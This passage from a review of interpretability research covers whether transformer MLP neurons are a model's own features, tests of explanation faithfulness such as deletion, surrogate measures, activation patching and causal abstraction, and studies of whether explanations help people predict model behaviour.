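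Neurons are useful and take less compute to use than a sparse autoencoder. But steering a model with them successfully doesn't make them the model's own features, and the same is true of an autoencoder's directions.

### How much depends on the thresholds

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation a researcher still counts and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because of a fault in the tool, which used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". He didn't think a single score was important but included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

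The Goodfire paper's case for ignoring weak activations is based on one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per piece of text to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In all four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

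| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons. If researchers described only the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's activations, as Goodfire did, more than two-thirds of the activations that Gemma needs would have no tested description. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in Goodfire's own model, but that figure leaves out an expert that is always on. When that expert is included, inneratom-ai puts the share at about 18% under the same rule, or 12% with a better way of choosing which neurons to keep.

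Dividing text among a model's experts may make its neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that only receives legal texts will look like a specialist in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same pieces of text with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That check hasn't yet covered Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which piece of text it receives. No one outside Goodfire has published a test of the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai is planning one.

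The choice of test texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. People most want explanations in these cases, and a neuron that is easy to interpret on ordinary web text may behave differently in them.

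### Compared with what?

Comparisons with random baselines cast doubt on results from sparse autoencoders, and studies of neurons need them just as much. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people and found "activity" related to emotions. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against a stated alternative.

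One alternative is that any direction in the same network would be as easy to describe as a neuron. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes, which is the right comparison, but their headline 95% is relative to random text, and their headline 73% is relative to the most performance that could be recovered. By themselves, these figures show that people can describe neurons, but not that they can describe them better than other directions. Cammarata's 90% has the same limitation. An untrained network would be another useful baseline, as it was for sparse autoencoders.

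Some earlier results suggest that neurons are not the model's own features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and has the same kind of faults, but that reply doesn't apply to language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) found that in three open models, splitting a neuron's activity into several meanings predicted its activations better than a single description did. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* looked for neurons dedicated to one kind of fact. It found different neurons depending on the signal used to look for them, and the overlap between kinds of fact was structural, not a side effect of facts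 about the same subjects.

The first replies to Goodfire mostly asked for wider tests and didn't defend superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) but not in the neurons. The residual stream has much more need to save space, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A Goodfire method that divides an MLP's weights into working parts also produced fewer active parts than there are neurons, so the model doesn't seem short of neurons.

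If Linsefors is right, both camps are partly correct. Researchers could interpret the neurons directly, but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream between them.

### If the claim holds

If neurons were the model's own features, the architecture would supply the list of features. This is possible because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so a neuron isn't interchangeable with an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Two research teams would start from the same units, with no seed or dictionary size to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have the variables their kind of explanation requires, and critics who doubt that a network has one correct set of features would have a harder case to make.

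The conflict between the two vocabularies would also shrink. Many neurons have short descriptions in plain English, so an explanation could use the model's own features and human words at once. The descriptions would often name concepts that nobody had thought to look for, such as "faces the camera and looks the same on both sides". People understand that concept immediately, but it wouldn't be on a list drawn up in advance for a concept bottleneck or TCAV, so researchers would still have to study the model to find it.

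Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation made of neurons can be too long to follow. The largest Gemma model needs about 286,000 neurons for each piece of text, and nobody can follow an account with that many steps. Explanations of single behaviours may need far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that a small circuit of neurons can be faithful to what a model does on a particular task. For anything broader, somebody would have to group the neurons, and the architecture doesn't determine how.

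## Measuring whether an explanation is true to the model

Researchers have to check an explanation against the model, whether it uses neurons, learned directions or human concepts. They have no correct explanation to compare it with, so they use indirect tests, though a false explanation can pass any of them. They delete what the explanation marks as important, scramble the model's weights, predict the outputs from the explanation alone, or change activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

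### Deletion

If a heat map marks a zebra's flank as important, a researcher can grey out the flank in the image, run the classifier again and see how far the zebra score falls. Usually the researcher removes several parts of the image, starting with the one ranked highest, and takes a steep drop in the score as a sign that the explanation is faithful.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compares the versions of this test that designers of concept-discovery methods use. ACE greys out the pixels that show a concept. MCD, which represents each concept by a group of directions, fills the removed area with invented image content. CDISCO sets the weights associated with a concept to zero, and CRAFT sets the concept itself to zero inside the activation. Kumar and Ahuja consider all of these unreliable.

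One reason is that it isn't clear what deleting something means. The earlier OR/AND model outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. Setting the first input to 0 changes nothing, so that input seems not to matter, but setting it to 1 changes the output to 1, so it seems to matter a great deal. Averaging over all the values the input could have had is more accurate, but a patch of a photo has far too many possible replacements. Deleting a concept should also leave other concepts alone, but painting the flank grey removes the fur along with the stripes.

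The other reason is that the altered inputs, like LIME's altered copies, don't resemble anything in the training data. The zebra score may fall because the picture looks strange, even if the flank didn't matter. Madsen and colleagues' remedy, which is to change the training, works only if someone can retrain the model.

Deletion also misses anything that has a backup. Suppose a model answers "yes" when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Deleting either input by setting it to 0 leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. The self-repair that the DeepMind team found in language models causes the same problem on a larger scale.

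These faults can change which method looks best. HU-MCD's designers concluded from a deletion test that it was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD. When Kumar and Ahuja measured both methods another way, HU-MCD was more faithful only when the methods used few concepts.

### Randomisation

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), the paper that compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, also proposed a test that doesn't require deleting anything. The researcher explains a trained network's answer, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation describes something the network learned, it should change, because the network no longer contains it. Some popular heat maps hardly changed. Researchers have since applied the same idea beyond heat maps, for instance in the random baselines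 for sparse autoencoders.

A method that fails this test has a problem, but a method can pass without explaining anything about the network. For example, a method could add up all the network's weights and use the total to pick a picture at random. The picture would change whenever the weights did, so the method would pass.

Even a failure needs careful interpretation. If a photo shows one bright object on a black background, and "deleting" a pixel means making it black, then deleting pixels can change a network's output only if they belong to the object. Correct heat maps for a trained and an untrained network could therefore look much alike.

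### Predicting the output from the explanation

A surrogate test measures output faithfulness directly. Kumar and Ahuja define it in general terms, and in practice it amounts to

```
error(E) = average over inputs x of  d( f(x), s(E(x)) )
```

Here f is the model, E(x) is the explanation of its answer for input x, s is the surrogate that turns the explanation into a predicted output, and d is a measure of distance. An error of 0 means the explanations are enough to reproduce every output.

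The result depends heavily on which surrogates the researcher allows. If the surrogate s can be anything, the "explanation" of a photo could be the photo itself and the surrogate could be a copy of the network, which would give an error of 0 without teaching anyone anything. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, since a reader has to do the surrogate's calculation to get from the explanation to the answer. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, and d to cover all the classes, not just the winning one.

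Their own measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), applies to explanations that list a few concepts for each class, with a direction and an importance for each concept. The surrogate is a weighted sum:

```
predicted score for class i = α₁·c₁ + α₂·c₂ + …
```

c₁ is how strongly the first concept for that class is present in the activation, and α₁ is its importance. Suppose an explanation of an invented classifier uses two concepts, and a photo scores 0.8 for "stripes" and 0.6 for "mane".

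| Class | Explanation | Predicted score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 × stripes + 1 × mane | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Horse | 0 × stripes + 2 × mane | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |

SURF reports two errors. The first is the average gap between the model's scores and the explanation's, which here is (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. This error is hard to interpret because raw scores vary in scale from model to model. The second compares the probabilities that the standard formula produces from those scores. The model gives "zebra" 95% and the explanation gives it 86%, so the explanation misplaces about 0.09 of the total probability. The most likely class dominates this second error. A measure that checked only the top answer would find no error here, because both columns put "zebra" first.

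### Random concepts as a check on the measures

Measures of faithfulness need testing too. Kumar and Ahuja took an image classifier with 101 classes and started from an explanation they knew to be right, the weights of the network's own last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. A sound measure should find no error at first and more at each step. These are the errors in probability according to SURF and two earlier measures, which came with the concept-discovery methods ICE and ConceptSHAP:

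| Measure | Correct explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure uses the concepts to rebuild the activation, then runs the network's own last layer on it. The measure ignores the importances, so it detected random directions but not random importances. ConceptSHAP's measure rated the completely random explanation far above the correct one. Its surrogate includes a network with about a million weights of its own, which is presumably large enough to learn to get the answer from numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

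Counting matching answers would also have been misleading. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still agreed with the model's top answer 97.5% of the time, even though most of the probability was in the wrong place.

SURF was bound to do well at the first step because its surrogate has the same form as the last layer, which served as the correct explanation. The check is a minimum requirement, but surprisingly, two measures in use didn't meet it.

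### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept-discovery methods, allowing each one five concepts per class. On the same image classifier they got these results:

| Method | Error in probability | Top answer matched |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
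| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability in the wrong place, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In a supplement, they report that the sparse autoencoder also had the lowest error in probability on two older image classifiers, at 0.567 and 0.226. On a model that guesses people's ages from photos, the sparse autoencoder's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average. That is a large gap, given that the model's own guesses were off by 5.14 years on average.

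As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated, and four other methods barely improved or got worse.

Some of these methods do badly on SURF. CRAFT, for example, finds the concepts for "zebra" using only images that the model classifies as zebras, but SURF also tests those concepts on photos of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as a main cause of the errors. Someone who only wants to know why the model classified an image as a zebra may not mind that the explanation gives an inaccurate zebra score to a photo of a piano.

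SURF also covers only the step from the last activation to the output, and it doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly. If a direction labeled "stripes" really responds to short fur, the score stays the same. Reconstruction error, the usual test of text descriptions and sparse autoencoders, has the same weakness.

### Swapping values between inputs

Interventions can test the steps as well as the output. In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces part of an activation with a value from another input:

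1. Run the model on a base input.
2. Run it on a source input and record the activation where the explanation locates some variable.
3. Run the base input again with the recorded value in that place.
4. Compare the new output with the one the explanation predicts.

People learn to add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1 and carrying 1 to the tens column, which gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 produces no carry. If a language model adds the same way, and a researcher copies only the carry value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

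Patching has an advantage over deletion because it inserts a value the model actually produces. But the inserted value may combine with the other values in a way that no ordinary input would produce, such as 7 plus 4 without a carry.

*Causal abstraction* extends this from one variable to a whole algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. For every permitted intervention i on the network,

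```
τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)
```

where τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Barbiero and colleagues' diagram also has two routes to one result, but here the routes must also agree when somebody interferes with the calculation halfway.

One of their examples is a task from animal psychology. Given two pairs of shapes, the network has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain matching shapes or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match and then compares the two results.

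| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Pairs alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; star, star | yes | yes | yes |
| Source: circle, square; star, star | no | yes | no |
| Base with the first value from the source | no | yes | no |

The last row is the prediction to test. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-made network in which it's easy to see where to intervene. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. The neurons have equal values only when these inputs match, so together they represent "the first pair matches". The researcher therefore swaps the values of both.

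Trained networks rarely match an algorithm so neatly. In earlier work on this task, Atticus Geiger and other colleagues found directions in a trained network that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but no groups of neurons that did. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates between many pairs of inputs and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs that produce matching answers.

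High accuracy would help both sides of the dispute about vocabulary, because "the first pair matches" is a human concept and, if the test can be trusted, would also be a variable that the network computes and uses. This method is close to a practical test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Many explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network on the same task as the OR/AND model, outputting 1 when its two inputs differ. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every candidate explanation.

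They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the task by themselves. They tested every possible part with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logical operations (such as AND and OR) that fit the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 explanations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

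They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many recipes for detecting a difference. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round", which has different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both passed the swap test perfectly. Between them, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways. (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is.)

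Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The search that began with circuits never found exactly one explanation for a network, and the search that began with algorithms did so for fewer than 2% of networks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

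Some of these numbers probably overstate the problem. The search for circuits is a deletion test, so it can find a part of the network that does the task alone but that the whole network doesn't rely on. The task also has only four basic inputs, so it rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell between one task and four, but didn't clearly fall beyond that. They accept that large language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

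A pragmatist has little reason to mind if several explanations all let us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe that a network has one ur-explanation. These results are compatible with that belief, but they mean an explanation can pass the usual tests perfectly without being the right one.

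Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and include a justification for whatever it leaves out.

### A flexible enough map makes any algorithm pass

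Distributed alignment search originally allowed only rotations as the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, and some features may not lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that does the task.

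This is possible under four conditions. The set of possible inputs must be finite or countable, as it is for text and digital images. Different inputs must produce different activations in each layer, so that an activation always identifies its input. For every possible output, each layer must have an activation that leads to it. Finally, the network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

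Under these conditions, the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Like a huge lookup table, it can identify the input from the activation and return the values the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the reverse map looks up an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network only has to turn that activation into an answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare their proof to an extreme form of overfitting.

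They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They had Pythia language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the name of the other person. With a flexible map, the algorithm passed the swap test with 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, since it assumes a network that gets the right answers.

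Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that for the largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The score for a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes the linear map seem more faithful to the model, but the researchers say they can't support that impression with a formal argument.

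### Why assumptions about features are unavoidable

If every algorithm can score 100% on every network, a score of 100% carries no information. The test is useful only when the researcher limits the maps, and any limit is an assumption about how the network stores its features. Allowing no transformation assumes that each variable has its own neurons, while allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, assumes that variables lie along directions in activation space.

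The swap test can't check that assumption. If an algorithm fails the test with linear maps, either the network doesn't use the algorithm or it stores the algorithm's variables in some other form. A more flexible map might find those variables, but it might also seem to find variables that the network doesn't have. Researchers therefore have to settle what counts as the model's own features before they can test whether an explanation uses them.

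The preference for "mine or yours" over "black or white" in Othello-GPT depends on a similar assumption. Researchers can read "mine or yours" with a weighted sum, but that is a good reason to prefer it only if they already expect features to be linear.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps doesn't remove the danger. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear maps can find variables that the model doesn't use in the way the test suggests.

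Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is −3 if the subject of the sentence is "man" and 3 if it is "woman", but nothing later in the model uses it to choose the verb. The second does determine the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". It is −1 for both sentences, because both subjects are singular. A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between the two numbers. Swapping the value along that direction from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence raises both numbers by 3:

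```
"man" before the swap:  (−3, −1)  →  "is"
"man" after the swap:   ( 0,  2)  →  "are"
```

It now looks as if the model makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, which is nonsense. The swap has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. (The numbers are invented, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map with this effect in a real language model, using a slightly broader class of linear maps than rotations.)

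That result is implausible, but the carry in addition is a more plausible variable, and a standard benchmark had already proposed it. Rotations failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B. The broader maps seemed to succeed, but when the researchers deleted the two dimensions those maps had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model evidently relied on them little. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The model may also still store a carry in some non-linear form.

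They also varied the activations within those two dimensions and mapped how the output changed. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), the two directions could be lined up. Researchers can run this check after a successful swap test.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier warned of a related illusion, in which a swap works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway doesn't by itself make an explanation false. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that their method still predicts and controls the model. That defence is reasonable if the goal is control. In the carry example, though, a swap can control the answer through dimensions the model hardly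 needs for addition.

### Replies

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps and relate it to an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to keep a loose definition, and are inclined to say that a network carries out an algorithm if some map, however strange, gives a researcher full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation.

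They also require a good explanation to predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike, and the explanation is that the child checks each pair and compares the results. The child should then be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the explanation was wrong or applied only to shapes and faces. A map that works like a lookup table makes no prediction about arrows because it has no entry for them.

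Some evidence supports Geiger and colleagues. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who found variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

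Others restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, defines a network's representations using only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This would prevent a map from amplifying a small difference, but parasite features can also arise from rotations, which don't change lengths and so are still allowed.

Testing on new cases seems the better remedy because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores its features. Researchers still have to decide how new the cases should be. The flexible maps for the Pythia models scored well on new sentences, even when the model had random weights, and failed only when the sentences also contained new names.

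## Measuring whether people understand a model better

The tests of faithfulness don't involve a reader, so an explanation could pass all of them without anyone understanding it. To find out whether it helps people, researchers have to show it to them and measure what they can then do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels.

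- *Real tasks with real users.* Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of explanations while researchers count their errors. This tests what the explanation is for, so success is strong evidence. It also takes a lot of experts' time, and the result may not apply to other tasks. (DeepMind's proxy tasks are similar, but the users are the researchers themselves.)
- *Simplified tasks with people.* Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's answer. They cost less than experts, so researchers can recruit more of them and vary one thing at a time, such as how long they have to read. But people who do well at a simplified task may not do well at the real one.
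- *Formal proxies without people.* A program might count the rules in a model or the concepts in an explanation. This costs very little, but it says something about understanding only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks it.

### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability tests belong to the middle level. People predict a model's answers before and after they see explanations, and the gain is the score.

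Suppose the classifier that recognises fish by the fishermen's fingers answers "fish" whenever a photo shows fingers. A volunteer studies some photos along with the classifier's answers, doesn't spot the pattern, and predicts its answers for four new photos. The volunteer then sees explanations that highlight the fingers in the photos already studied, and predicts the answers for the same four new photos again.

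| New photo | Classifier's answer | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in someone's hands | fish | fish | fish |
| Fish in an aquarium | no fish | fish | no fish |
| Hand holding a cup | fish | no fish | fish |
| Empty beach | no fish | no fish | no fish |

The volunteer goes from two correct predictions out of four to all four, a gain of 50 percentage points. The false explanation "scales mattered" would have produced no gain. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when the classifier is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird photos, scores how well people predict the model separately from how well they name the bird.

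The explanations must be for other photos because many explanations reveal the model's answer. LIME's, for example, can include the model's predicted probability. The classifier is also wrong on half of the new photos, so the volunteer can't do well just by recognising fish.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine these controls. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about two kinds of model, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In a second version of the test, the students saw an input with the model's answer and predicted the model's answer to an edited copy of that input.

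Before seeing explanations, the students were right in about 63% of cases for reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points for incomes, and a method that shows a similar known example raised it by almost 10 points on edited inputs. These estimates have margins of error of about 9 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. It also made 20 overlapping comparisons, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains.

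In one failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the explanation was that "bittersweet" alone was nearly always enough for that answer. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict that the answer would change.

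The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. A combination of several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict what the model does.

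### Can people spot a wrong answer?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. They ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, mostly on photos of birds, and usually hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations. They compared four methods. GradCAM draws a heat map for a network that has already been trained. BagNet is a network that adds up scores for small patches of the photo, and its heat map shows those scores. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photo to parts of training photos.

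In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and said whether they believed the answer. In another, they saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one.

| Method | Believed correct answers | Believed wrong answers | Picked the right answer out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
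| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photos the model got right. The explanations helped less when the model was wrong, which is when people most needed them. In those cases, people picked the right answer 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet, compared with 25% for guessing.

The BagNet result is the most relevant to the dispute about vocabulary. BagNet always chooses the class whose heat map has the highest total, so people could in principle work out its answer from the maps. Asked to do this, they succeeded 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% when it was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues think people struggled because the maps for different classes look too similar.

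The results for the other two networks are harder to interpret. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores that such models use and sorted the matched parts by class, which many of the models don't do. HIVE's designers had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming. (Ramaswamy and colleagues later used HIVE's design in the study behind their limit of 32 concepts.)

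### Confidence without accuracy

People in HIVE believed many wrong answers, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations were the cause. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers then predicted its answers to related questions, first without and then with GPT-4's written explanation of the original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

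Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The inference was plausible, but the detail it relied on didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

That study measured people's confidence in their own predictions, which is different from trust in the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment on trust in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI more, without judging what the explanation said. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, switching to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong.

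Checking the evidence may protect people better than reading an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less, though both correlations were weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking rather than the reverse.

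Some explanations improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people worked with an AI. All three kinds of explanation made people better at detecting deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. On the second task, the explanations contained little that people couldn't work out from the text and the AI's answer.

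### Does a more faithful explanation help?

Researchers usually assume that people will understand a model better if its explanations are more faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. To each curve, they added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size. A heat map marked where the peak or valley was but not which of the two it was, so people could see the explanation during the test without being given the answer.

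One group got accurate heat maps. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true one. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who named the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
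| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the heat maps with 70% overlap were almost useless, and reducing the overlap further changed little. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret. With accurate heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but many of the others were close to guessing. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, 40% and 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with the best.

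These results make it hard to judge how much a small improvement on a faithfulness benchmark matters. An improvement may make no difference to readers if the explanation is still too inaccurate to use, and even a perfect explanation can fail to help many of them. But the study used an artificial task, a simulated AI and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't establish how accurate explanations must be in other settings.

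### Language models as readers

A sparse autoencoder can have a hundred thousand directions, too many to test on volunteers, so researchers often use a language model in place of human readers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced the usual procedure.

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates it.
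2. A language model that sees only the description predicts the neuron's activation on each word or piece of a word in a set of test passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose the description is "words for fish" and the passage is "She caught a trout".

| | She | caught | a | trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

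The correlation is 0.94, which is below 1 because the description doesn't cover "caught". Predicting 10 instead of 6 doesn't lower the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Real scores are much lower. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average of 0.16 for a sample of 400 neurons from the original release. This may be partly due to the simulated reader, since Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that the language models were still worse than people at predicting activations from a description.

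Detection is a simpler version of the test, in which the judge only has to say which passages activate the neuron or direction at all. In *SAEBench* (2025), the judge gets a description and 14 passages, ten chosen at random and four chosen from those that activate the direction. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time, so a score of 80% is only about nine percentage points better than that.

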